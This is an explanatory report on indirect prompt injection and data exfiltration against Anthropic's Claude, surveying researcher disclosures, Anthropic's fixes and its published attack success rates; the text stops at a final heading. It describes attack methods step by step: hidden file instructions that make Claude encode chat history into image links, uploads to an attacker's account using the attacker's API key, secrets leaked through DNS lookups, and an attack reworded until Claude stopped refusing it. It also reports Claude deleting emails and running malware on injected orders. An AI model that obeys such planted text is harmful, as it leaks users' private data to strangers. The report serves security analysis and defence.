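# How Anthropic has answered reports that Claude can be tricked into leaking data

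## How hidden instructions make Claude leak data

People use Claude, an AI model from the US company Anthropic, in a chat app, in a browser extension and as an agent, a program in which the model takes actions such as running code or sending email. In all of these settings, Claude reads material that its user did not write, such as web pages, incoming email and documents from strangers. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text in this material, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction. Researchers call the injection indirect when it reaches the model through a document, page or message rather than from the user. Attackers often aim for exfiltration, which means moving private data out of a system to someone not entitled to it.

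Johann Rehberger has reported leaks of this kind to Anthropic since July 2023 and writes about them on his blog, Embrace The Red. He set up teams of in-house attackers at Microsoft and Uber, according to CCC's *Speaker Profile*. In August 2025 he was publishing one report a day on flaws in AI tools from many vendors. In *The Summer of Johann*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the series a "fantastic and horrifying demonstration" of how widespread the problem still was.

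The company Preamble discovered the attack and privately reported it to OpenAI in May 2022 (Rehberger, 2024, *Trust No AI*). That September, Willison named it prompt injection (2022, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*). At that point most people assumed that the attacker was the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker with no access to the chat can leave instructions in text that the model will later retrieve. It demonstrated this against Microsoft's Bing Chat, using text on a web page that the user could not see. The user is the victim of such an attack, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker, talking a model into output its maker forbids. Willison has complained that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the vendor that doesn't concern them.

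### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. It keeps nothing between calls, so a chat app resends the earlier conversation at every turn. Rehberger (2023) notes in a slide from *Prompt Injections in the Wild* that the prompt contains everything, with context, instructions and input data together. If a user uploads a report and asks for a summary, the report and the request are in the same sequence of tokens, so the model may follow a sentence in the report that reads like a request.

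Older computer systems had the same weakness, and engineers fixed it. The early telephone network carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could control the switch by whistling. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2024) explains in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* that a redesign in the 1980s fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel. Databases had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field. Programmers now send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the database engine cannot treat the input as a command.

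In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models lack the separate mechanisms for instructions and data that databases have. They only predict the next token. His example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring model to approve it. He therefore prefers to think of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them.

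Developers label each stretch of text so that the model can tell the operator's standing instructions from the user's words, its own earlier output and the results of its tools. A web page arrives under the tool label, which is supposed to mean that the model may use the content but should never follow instructions in it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep track of these labels. They put identical passages of ordinary web text under different labels and trained a detector to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Since the words were the same each time, the detector could learn only from the label's effect on that activity. When they ran it on injected text, its output matched the role that the text imitated rather than the role on its label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent exfiltrate data, the attacks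 succeeded 2% of the time where the measured role confusion was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest. Their closest case study was an open model from OpenAI, so applying the result to Claude takes some inference, but Claude also has to tell its user's words from a stranger's within one sequence of tokens.

In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) tried to build a boundary between instructions and data into the model. A model first turns each token into a list of numbers, and they rotated those lists for every data token, so that the same word has one representation as an instruction and another as data. Models trained this way kept the two apart better and resisted attacks better on injection benchmarks, without any special safety training, but they were not immune. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) still lists separation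 as a research direction. It describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful practices that do not amount to a hard security boundary.

### What a theft needs

A model can follow an attacker's instruction without leaking any data. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three conditions that together make data theft possible: the agent has access to private data; it is exposed to untrusted content, which can include text from an attacker; and it can communicate externally in a way that could send the data out.

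Anthropic gives an example that meets all three conditions. A user asks Claude to read recent emails and draft replies to any meeting requests. One email, apparently from a vendor, contains instructions in white text on a white background to forward every message containing the word "confidential" to an outside address before drafting the replies. The inbox is the private data, the vendor's email is the untrusted content, and the ability to forward mail is the means of sending data out. An assistant that could read the same inbox but could not send anything might still write a bad draft, but the confidential messages would stay in the inbox.

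So a defender needs to remove only one of the three, but two of them are hard to give up. Access to private data is usually the reason for having an assistant, and an assistant that reads nothing from strangers cannot handle email or browse the web. Willison (2026), in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, considers the third, a way to send data out, generally the easiest to remove. Vendors seem to agree. His 2025 essay lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found the flaw, and he says the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the data had taken.

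### The image leak of 2023

Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* documents Rehberger's first published case against Claude, which shows the mechanism in its simplest form. Claude's chat app let users upload files and displayed Claude's answers with formatting, including pictures. To show a picture, Claude wrote a short piece of text containing the picture's web address, and the app turned that text into an image.

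The attack began when a user uploaded a file from an untrusted source. The file contained instructions in the middle of otherwise ordinary prose, and Claude followed them. It encoded the earlier messages of the conversation so that they could form part of a web address, then wrote an image link to the attacker's server with the encoded messages at the end. When the app rendered the link as an image, the user's browser automatically requested the address, which sent the chat history to the server. The user did not have to click anything, and the attack worked even if the server returned no image.

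Rehberger reported this to Anthropic on 12 July 2023. The company validated the report on 18 July and closed it on 26 July. As far as he could tell from outside, Anthropic fixed the problem by making the app show a "Show Image" button instead of loading such images automatically. He wrote that the fix "isn't perfect" but did stop the leak from happening automatically. In his conference slides that August, he marked Bing Chat as fixed, Claude as mitigated and ChatGPT, whose maker had declined to act, as "won't fix".

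The leak required two separate faults. Claude followed instructions from a file when it should have followed only the user's, and the product loaded images from any server on the internet without asking, which created an exit channel (any route by which data can leave). Without that channel, an attacker could have spoiled an answer but learned nothing. The browser would also have had no link containing the chat history to load if Claude had ignored the file's instructions.

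Anthropic's repair blocked the route by which data left the app, but it did not make Claude less likely to follow text in an uploaded file or to compose the link. That was a sensible choice for a two-week repair, since a change to how an app displays images is small and easy to check, and nobody in 2023 knew how to make a model reliably ignore instructions from an untrusted source. However, such a repair protects only the app where it is installed. In December 2024, some seventeen months after the first report, Rehberger announced that Anthropic had fixed a data leak in Claude's iOS app (quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog, 2024). That leak also relied on the app rendering image addresses during a prompt injection attack. Other companies' products had similar gaps. When OpenAI finally added a check on images to ChatGPT in December 2023, the iOS app did not yet have it (Willison, 2023). *Trust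 No AI* lists eleven products with the image flaw and adds that mobile and desktop versions often share it.

Images are only one of many channels. Data can also leak through the addresses contacted when chat programs fetch link previews, users click links, or agents look up network names or call web services. Anthropic later gave Claude a tool for fetching web pages and blocked the 2023 trick by not letting Claude compose its own addresses. The tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already fetched. In July 2026 Willison described how the researcher Ayush Paul had exploited the links on fetched pages. Paul built a site on which the order of Claude's visits spelled out private facts, and recovered a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed that channel by stopping the tool from following such links.

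### Where a defence can act

Training is the only available defence that directly targets the model's tendency to obey hidden instructions. Anthropic shows Claude injections inside simulated web content during training and rewards it for identifying and refusing them. It is less clear what the model learns from this. Ye and colleagues distinguish a model that recognises a web page as data, and so ignores commands in it however an attacker phrases them, from one that has only learned what attacks tend to look like. The second kind does well until someone invents a new phrasing. They think current defences mostly depend on such memorised patterns, and cite findings that human attackers succeed almost every time against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

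Automated checks around the model can also defend against hidden instructions without relying on Claude's own judgement. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two such checks, a probe and a classifier, in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In auto mode, the classifier approves Claude's actions instead of the user. The probe scans tool results, such as files and web pages, and attaches a warning if the content looks like an attempt to hijack Claude. The classifier then checks each risky action before Claude carries it out. Its input includes the user's messages and the proposed action, but not the tool results or Claude's explanations, so hostile text in a file cannot reach it and Claude cannot talk it into approving an action. If a file has led Claude to try to send a list of passwords to an outside address, the classifier can still detect that the user never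 asked for this. These checks reduce how often attacks succeed, but they miss some.

The remaining defence is containment, which limits what the agent can reach, whatever the model decides. This is usually done with a sandbox, a closed computing environment with restricted access to files and the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* distinguishes containment from training and classifiers, which only shape what the agent tends to do. A password that never enters the sandbox cannot be leaked from it. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher sent an employee what looked like a routine request to run a prompt. The prompt told Claude to read cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, defences built around the user's intentions had no basis for blocking it. Anthropic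 concluded that only limits on files and network traffic would have stopped the leak.

The "Show Image" button of 2023 only partly met this standard. The app enforced it regardless of what Claude wrote, but left the final decision to the user, and users tend to approve requests. According to Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code users accept about 93% of permission requests. Those users are mostly developers reviewing commands, so the figure may not apply to chat users deciding whether to load an image, but it gives little reason to rely on them to refuse.

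A sandbox with no network and no access to the user's files is very safe but not very useful, so vendors loosen the restrictions, commonly with an allowlist of internet domains that the agent may contact without asking. Allowing a domain also allows everything that anyone can do through it. Rehberger exploited this weakness in a 2025 report on Anthropic's Files API.

People still disagree about how far checks around the model can replace hard limits. When Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code plans in August 2026, one of its employees said the announcement should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that the classifier works better than asking tired humans to approve every step, but wanted more independent confirmation. He preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that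 an attacker could use to do harm.

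## When Anthropic treats a leak as a security vulnerability

Claude's chat app, claude.ai, can run code in a sandbox on Anthropic's servers, for example to build a spreadsheet or analyse a data file. In 2025 Anthropic let this sandbox make network requests so that Claude could download the software packages such code often needs. The default setting, "Package managers only", limited these requests to a short allowlist of domains. Rehberger noticed that the first domain on the list belonged to Anthropic. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes what an attacker could do with that domain.

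### The Files API report

The entry was the address of Anthropic's API, which other software uses to access Claude. Each request to the API carries a key, a secret string that identifies an account. One part of the API, the Files API, stores uploaded files in that account. The sandbox allowed requests to this address no matter whose key they carried. Code running in one person's sandbox could therefore upload a file to an attacker's account if the attacker supplied their own key along with the hidden instructions.

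In Rehberger's demonstration, a user asked Claude to summarise a document from the attacker. Instructions in the document made Claude find the user's most recent conversation, using a new feature for searching past chats, and save it as a file in the sandbox. Claude then ran code that used the attacker's key to upload the file to the attacker's account. Rehberger said each file could be up to 30MB and that an attacker could send several. Hackread's *Study*, an article on later research into the same channel, puts the limit at 500MB.

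The attack worked on the first attempt. Claude then refused it for some time, apparently because a key in the middle of a document looked suspicious, until Rehberger found a version that worked reliably.

Rehberger reported the leak on 25 October 2025 through HackerOne, a platform that handles security reports for companies. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as "explicitly out of scope", saying it considered the leak a model safety issue, meaning a fault in how the model behaves. Anthropic changed its mind after Rehberger published his findings, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*. On 30 October he updated his post to say Anthropic had confirmed that data exfiltration flaws of this kind were in scope and that it should not have closed the report. Anthropic blamed a "process hiccup" and said it would work on it.

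### Two readings of one leak

HackerOne keeps dated versions of Anthropic's earlier disclosure policy, which the company has since replaced (Anthropic, 2026). The version dated 7 October 2025, in force when Rehberger filed his report, covered technical vulnerabilities and gave misconfigurations as its first example. It excluded "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and "content issues with model prompts and responses", and gave a separate email address for safety issues and jailbreaks. Prompt injection was on neither list. A reviewer could have classed the report as an adversarial test of a model because of the hidden instructions, or as a misconfiguration because of the allowlist. The leak required both faults, as the 2023 image leak had.

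Anthropic's first answer is defensible. The sandbox blocked every domain that was not on the list, and the API stored a file for an account with a valid key. Both worked as designed, and the mistake was Claude's decision to obey instructions in a document. Anthropic had also warned users about this risk. *Create and edit files with Claude*, its help page for the feature, says that hidden instructions in a file or website can trick Claude into sending information from its context to malicious third parties. It recommends that users monitor Claude and stop it if they see it using data unexpectedly. Rehberger quoted this passage in his post, so he didn't accuse Anthropic of hiding the risk.

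He objected to the default setting. A user who sees the name "Package managers only" may assume that the setting is secure, and it was not. "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries," he wrote, and this leak required an adversary. He proposed that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. This fix would work even if Claude kept obeying every hidden instruction it met, which is a good reason to think that at least part of the fault lay in the product.

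Telling users to watch Claude is also a weak substitute for fixing the flaw. Willison called it "unfairly outsourcing the problem", as quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Claude’s File Feature Poses Security Risks*. To follow the advice here, a user who had asked for a summary would have had to notice an upload in the code Claude was running, realise that a request to Anthropic's own address was hostile, and stop it in time. Few users could do that, and those who most need the protection are the least likely to manage it.

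Anthropic's reversal made such leaks reportable, but a vendor can accept a report without fixing the flaw.

### The same channel in Cowork and claude.ai

In January 2026 Anthropic released a research preview of Claude Cowork, an agent that does office work with the files in a folder the user selects. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the user's real one. Its network allowlist, the list of addresses it can connect to, included Anthropic's API. Willison (2026) pointed out on 14 January, in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, that the list was meant to protect users against prompt injections that steal data.

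The security firm PromptArmor had shown how to get around it two days after the release. In its *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, the user connected a folder of confidential property documents and uploaded a file found online that appeared to be instructions for analysing real estate. Hidden text in the file made Claude upload the largest document it could find to the attacker's account. The stolen document, a loan estimate, contained financial figures and partial social security numbers, and Cowork never asked the user to approve anything. The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model. In a second test, Claude Opus 4.5, which resists injections better, also leaked customer records through the same channel.

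PromptArmor said Anthropic had acknowledged Rehberger's finding but not fixed it. PromptArmor published without waiting for a fix because Anthropic already knew of the risk and had left users to manage it, telling them to watch for suspicious actions and keep sensitive files away from Cowork. Anthropic then moved quickly. By 16 January, it had confirmed plans to update the virtual machine and how it interacts with the API, according to Apostol (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

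Two months later the channel turned up again in claude.ai, where Rehberger had first found it. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) describes an attack that researchers at Oasis Security built from three flaws. A search advertisement showed a genuine Claude address but redirected the visitor to a link that opened a new chat with a prompt already filled in. Part of that prompt was invisible. When the user pressed Enter, Claude followed the invisible part, searched the user's past conversations for sensitive material and uploaded it with the attacker's key. The attack needed no connected accounts or extra tools. By the time of publication on 18 March, almost five months after Rehberger's report, Anthropic had fixed the invisible text, but Luz wrote that it was still addressing the remaining issues, which included the upload.

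Anthropic gave its own account of the Cowork incident on 25 May 2026, in the engineering post on containment, and credited "a third-party disclosure" without naming anyone. Anthropic says the custom proxy, the program that filtered Cowork's network traffic, was what failed in its "most consequential incident". The proxy checked that a request was going to Anthropic's API and let it through. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a set of safe destinations, and it now accepts that listing its own API also permitted uploads to any Anthropic account.

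Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy intercepts requests to the API and passes only those that carry the session's own token, a temporary credential that Anthropic issues to that machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something for the sender. Anthropic says the check has to run inside the machine because, from the server's side, a request from Cowork looks like one from any other customer's software. Rehberger had proposed essentially the same restriction seven months earlier.

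In its post, Anthropic therefore places the fault in the network controls, as Rehberger had. But it goes too far in claiming that the model-level defences could not have helped because there was nothing anomalous for them to catch. That is true of the internal exercise in which an employee pasted in a malicious prompt. It fits the Files API attack less well, since Claude had repeatedly refused Rehberger's document, though not every time.

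The public record doesn't show whether claude.ai has received an equivalent repair. Anthropic's post describes how the company isolates the claude.ai sandbox but mentions a token check only for Cowork, as does InfoQ's July summary, *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork*. Luz's article, updated two days after Anthropic's post, still described the remaining issues as work in progress. As of 23 November 2026, Anthropic's help page for the sandbox still listed the API among the approved domains and advised users to monitor Claude, and it did not mention a token check. This doesn't prove that the channel is open, because the domain would stay on the list after a repair like Cowork's and companies often change their servers without announcing it. The sandbox runs on Anthropic's own infrastructure, so a check there should be no harder to install than one on a user's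 desktop.

Much still depends on the default setting. According to the same page, network access is on by default for individual plans and off for new Enterprise customers. For Team plans, the page lists it as off in one passage and on for package managers in another. Anthropic says that switching access off eliminates the risk "entirely", but notes that connections to outside services work regardless of the setting. It has also added a classifier that stops execution when it detects an injection. Even if claude.ai now checks tokens, the other listed domains may still pose a risk, as Rehberger thought it quite possible that some of them allowed similar leaks.

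### Anthropic's answers to other reports

Five months before the Files API report, Rehberger had found a leak in Claude Code that Anthropic handled very differently. Claude Code normally asks the user before it runs a command, but some commands were on a built-in list that needed no approval. Rehberger explains in Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* that four of them look up or contact a machine by its domain name. Such a lookup reaches a server run by the domain's owner, so an attacker who owns a domain can read any text the victim's computer adds in front of the domain name. Hidden instructions in a source code file made Claude read a secret key from the developer's machine and look up a name that contained the key. Anthropic rated the flaw 7.1 on the standard ten-point severity scale and fixed it in eleven days. The flaw also received a CVE number, an entry in the public catalogue of known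 flaws that administrators use to decide what to update.

The next day he reported a leak in Anthropic's connector for Slack, the workplace chat service, which let Claude read and post messages. Slack automatically visits links in a message to show a preview, so a link that Claude posted on an attacker's instructions could leak data just as the image links of 2023 had. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* explains that a careful user might miss this because the connector could be limited to a single private channel, which makes it seem safe to let Claude post there unsupervised. Adding two lines of code would have turned the previews off. Anthropic archived the connector two days after the report, while users were still downloading it more than 14,000 times a week. Rehberger could not tell whether his report had prompted the decision, because Anthropic stopped maintaining many of its connectors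 at about that time. The company told him it was comfortable with him publishing his findings.

Two older cases concern Claude's judgement more directly. In October 2024, days after Anthropic released a test version of computer use, which lets Claude operate a computer through its screen, Rehberger used a web page to ask Claude to download and launch a program. Claude did so, and the program gave him remote control of the machine. In Embrace The Red's *ZombAIs*, he called this a fundamental design problem of AI agents and acknowledged that Anthropic had been open about the danger in its documentation.

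The other case involves Unicode characters that Claude can read but screens do not display, so text that looks harmless to a person can contain instructions for the model. Anthropic did not regard this as a security vulnerability. In August 2025, Rehberger wrote in Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* that he still knew of no plan to fix it, although the newest Claude models sometimes refused such instructions. That left companies that build on Claude to fix it themselves. Amazon, whose programming assistant uses Claude, fixed the problem in its own product about a month after he reported it.

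| Report | Repair possible outside the model | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible Unicode instructions, 2024 | Strip the characters before Claude reads them | Not a vulnerability; no known plan to fix it as of August 2025 |
| Malware run through computer use, October 2024 | None proposed | A published warning already covered it |
| Claude Code DNS leak, 26 May 2025 | Require approval for four commands | Rated 7.1, fixed 6 June, CVE-2025-55284 |
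| Slack connector, 27 May 2025 | Turn off link previews | Archived 29 May, never patched, no CVE |
| Files API, 25 October 2025 | Tie the sandbox to the user's account | Closed in an hour, accepted 30 October, repair for Cowork described in May 2026 |

### Product faults and model faults

The simplest explanation of this record is that Anthropic repairs faulty product components but declines reports about the model's judgement. The DNS leak and the 2023 image leak fit the first part of this explanation. The malware demonstration fits the second, because no single component was at fault and Anthropic relied on a warning.

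The Slack connector does not fit this pattern. The fault was in ordinary code and a two-line patch was available, but Anthropic no longer wanted to maintain the connector. That is a normal reason for a software company to stop issuing patches, but it did not help the people who had already installed the connector.

The Unicode case is also not clearly a matter of model behaviour, because Anthropic could have filtered the characters out before they reached the model. According to Rehberger, OpenAI had done this for its own models. By calling the problem model behaviour, Anthropic made a choice about who should deal with it.

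Anthropic's explanation that it made a mistake with the Files API report is plausible. Its disclosure policy had the same exclusions when it accepted the DNS leak, which also depended on Claude obeying hidden text, and closing the report within an hour suggests hasty sorting more than a considered position. But a sorting error cannot explain why the channel was still open in January and March. The difficulty of the repair may explain it. Removing four commands from a list means users have to give a few more approvals, whereas Cowork cannot function without Anthropic's API, so the company had to build something new. Whether Anthropic still maintains the product, and how much a repair would disrupt it, seem to predict its response better than whether the flaw is in the product or the model. This conclusion is tentative because there are few cases and most of the accounts come from one researcher.

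Even when Anthropic accepts a report, it does not always disclose the flaw publicly. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that another researcher, Aonan Guan, used prompt injection to steal keys and other secrets through Anthropic's tool for reviewing code on GitHub. Anthropic paid him $100 but published no advisory and assigned no CVE, so users of older versions had no notice that they were at risk.

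Anthropic moved its disclosure programme into a paid bug bounty on 7 May 2026, and the new policy is more explicit about what counts as a vulnerability. Anthropic asks for reports of vulnerabilities in its "infrastructure and code" and excludes issues with "model content and responses", such as jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Ways around Claude Code's permission prompt count as vulnerabilities. But if a user has switched on automatic acceptance of edits and another program then runs a file that Claude changed, Anthropic holds the user responsible. Anthropic may also pay $100 for a report that leads it to document a risk.

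The policy still does not mention prompt injection. Anthropic told Rehberger in October 2025 that exfiltration flaws like the one he reported were in scope, but it has not added that to the policy. Whoever reviews the next such report will again have to decide whether it concerns the code or the model's responses.

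## What the published attack success rates measure

Anthropic publishes figures on how often Claude obeys hidden instructions, regardless of how its reviewers would classify the resulting leak. The figures appear in blog posts and in system cards, the long test reports it releases with its models. Each figure is an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts counted in a given test that achieve the attacker's goal.

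Since August 2025, the published attack success rates for Claude in the browser have ranged from over 30% to zero. Newer models and better safeguards explain part of that range, but the tests also changed.

### What a rate depends on

A test with a fixed list of known attacks shows whether a model can resist those attacks. An adaptive attacker changes the attack after seeing what fails and is usually harder to resist. Anthropic warns in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that fixed lists can give a false sense of security.

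An attacker's success also depends on the number of attempts. The card reports success rates both by attempt and by scenario, where a scenario is one prepared task, such as reading an inbox that contains a hostile email. The attempt-level rate is the fraction of all attempts that succeed, which is the relevant measure for an attacker with a single chance. The scenario-level rate is the fraction of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, which is more relevant for an attacker who can keep trying. In a coding test, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5, 0.56% of its attempts succeeded, but it succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios.

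Some attacks fail because Claude never sees them, for example when it doesn't open the page with the hidden text. Suppose a tester plants 100 attacks, Claude encounters 50, and 4 succeed. The success rate is 4% of all attacks but 8% of those encountered. Anthropic's browser tests since November 2025 have counted only the attacks that Claude encountered, which gives a higher figure and a better measure of the model's resistance.

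The rate also depends on which safeguards are running, on the grader (the person or program that decides whether an attack worked), and on whether the model uses extended thinking, which means reasoning in writing before it acts. In the July card, extended thinking raised the success rate against Claude Opus 4.8 from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser test but lowered it from 17.4% to 7.0% in the coding test, so there is no simple way to adjust for it when comparing published rates.

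### The 2025 browser tests

Anthropic began testing a browser extension with 1,000 users in August 2025. The extension let Claude read pages, click links and fill in forms. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports results from 123 test cases representing 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without mitigations and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, an email that appeared to come from the user's employer asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking for confirmation. The mitigations included better standing instructions for Claude, blocks on some high-risk websites and early classifiers.

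Anthropic ran these tests in an experimental autonomous mode. By default, Claude asked before taking high-risk actions such as purchases, so the 11.2% attack success rate applies to a riskier configuration than the one Anthropic recommended.

Anthropic also tested four types of attack specific to browsers, including form fields invisible to the user and instructions placed in a tab's title. The new mitigations reduced the success rate of these attacks from 35.7% to 0%. The post does not give the number of attempts, and results from four attack types are limited evidence that the mitigations stop all browser-specific attacks.

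The post also reported that the new mitigations brought the extension's attack success rate below that of Anthropic's older computer use feature. This showed that the extension improved on something Anthropic already offered, but not that either was safe.

In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate". He thought Anthropic's approach was the most open-eyed he had seen, but he struggled to imagine how releasing such an agent could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. He also thought it unreasonable to expect users to make good decisions about the risk.

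One reason to agree with him is that an attacker can use a single hostile page against every agent that reads it. If 10,000 agents read a page whose attack succeeds 11.2% of the time, the attacker can expect about 1,120 victims. But the rate applies only once Claude has encountered an attack, and most web pages contain none. The risk in an ordinary browsing session is therefore much lower than 11.2%, even though the attack may be worthwhile for the attacker.

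In November 2025 Anthropic published results from an adaptive automated attacker that tried and combined techniques known to work. The attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5, then a new model, it succeeded 8.0% of the time with no safeguards, 7.6% with the extension's original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Each figure came from a few thousand attempts.

If each attack has an independent 1.4% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is about 51% (1 − 0.986^50). At 11.2%, six attacks are enough to reach the same level. But real attacks are not independent. Fifty copies of an attack that Claude reliably detects may all fail, while an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts.

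Anthropic said it publishes these figures to help customers decide how to use its products and to encourage other companies to invest in the problem. It presented them as evidence of progress but not of a solution. VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported injection tests for Opus 4.8 in four settings (tool use, coding, computer use and the browser), while OpenAI reported a single score in one setting for GPT-5.5 and Google published no injection results for Gemini 3. Publishing the figures gives critics numbers to quote, but it also benefits Anthropic, whose more recent reports compare Claude's rates with higher ones for OpenAI's models.

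### What happened when Anthropic changed the test

By August 2026, the November test could no longer show which of Anthropic's newest models was better. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that none of the test's attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without probes or classifiers. Anthropic therefore retired the test.

The replacement used stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. Without safeguards, these attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5. With both probes and the action classifier running, none succeeded against Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and said all were in low-severity scenarios.

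| Browser test | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, August 2025 | Not named | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Adaptive attacker, November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Same test before retirement, August 2026 | Fable 5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 | 0% | Not reported |
| Red-teamers' attacks, August 2026 | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| Red-teamers' attacks, August 2026 | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
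| Red-teamers' attacks, August 2026 | Fable 5 | Not reported | 0.3% |

The attack success rate for Opus 4.5 with the strongest safeguards of November 2025 rose from 1.4% on that month's test to 16.7% on a later one. For the later test, Anthropic used different attacks and turned on extended thinking, which had been off in November. It also replaced the grader, which was no longer available, with a more capable system and manual review.

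The stronger attacks probably account for most of the increase. Anthropic says the new grading produces fewer false positives, which should lower the rate. Thinking may have raised the rate, but it less than doubled the rate in the Opus 4.8 browser test, while the rate for Opus 4.5 rose twelvefold.

The safeguards also reduced the success rate by much less on the new test. In November they had cut the rate against Opus 4.5 by more than 80%, from 8.0% to 1.4%, but against the red-teamers' attacks they cut it by only about 5%, from 17.6% to 16.7%. Earlier safeguards had also done worse on a later test. The pilot's mitigations halved the rate in August 2025, but against the adaptive attacker that November the original safeguards reduced it by only 5% to 22%, depending on the model. These are only two cases, and the newer action classifier works differently from a probe that looks for suspicious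 text, but they are a reason for caution about the latest success rates of zero.

The July system card gives more detail on what appears to be the same replacement test. The test used 129 environments that Anthropic had kept out of training, with ten attempts in each. Anthropic chose environments in which Claude would always see the attack, and a program checked whether the attack had worked. Without safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.8 with thinking succeeded in 31.5% of attempts, and the model was vulnerable in 81 of the 129 environments. With auto mode on, one of the 1,290 attempts succeeded (0.08%).

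Attacks on Opus 5 with thinking succeeded 3.7% of the time without safeguards and 0% with auto mode. *The Decoder* reported the result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Claude Mythos 5 also had a rate of zero with auto mode, although attacks on it succeeded 29.7% of the time without safeguards. The protected rate is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would resist an attack that got past the outer checks. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Fable and Mythos as one underlying model with different safeguards. If that was also true of version 5, the model that attacks hijacked almost 30% of the time had scored zero on the retired test.

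### Computer use

In computer use, the rates depend heavily on the number of attempts. VentureBeat, citing the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reported that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded.

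If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, an attacker with 200 tries would be almost certain to succeed. The published success rate for 200 tries is lower, which suggests that scenarios differ greatly, with attacks succeeding quickly in some and failing all 200 times in others. The 200-try percentages also match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic's July test used 14.

In that later test an adaptive attacker again had 200 attempts per scenario. These are the results with thinking on:

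| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Attempts that succeeded with probes | Scenarios broken without probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 of 14 |
| Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 1.46% | 4 of 14 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 0.46% | 4 of 14 |
| Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |

The 0.54% rate for Opus 5 is an average across 14 scenarios, but all of the roughly 15 successes in 2,800 attempts came from one of them. The attacker succeeded about once in every 13 tries in that scenario and never in the others.

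Anthropic considers these tests deliberately generous to the attacker, because a real attacker usually does not know the exact setup and risks detection with every attempt. This is a fair point about one company's private system, but it applies less to a product that anyone can buy, because attackers can practise on their own accounts, much as Rehberger kept changing his Files API attack until it worked reliably.

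The card also includes a benchmark built with outside partners, including the security firm Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. It uses 1,130 attacks, selected because they worked across several models, in 28 scenarios that include coding, computer use and other tools. The chance of a successful attack on Opus 5 was 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had their own, so the setup does not seem to have favoured Claude.

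### Zero successes in auto mode

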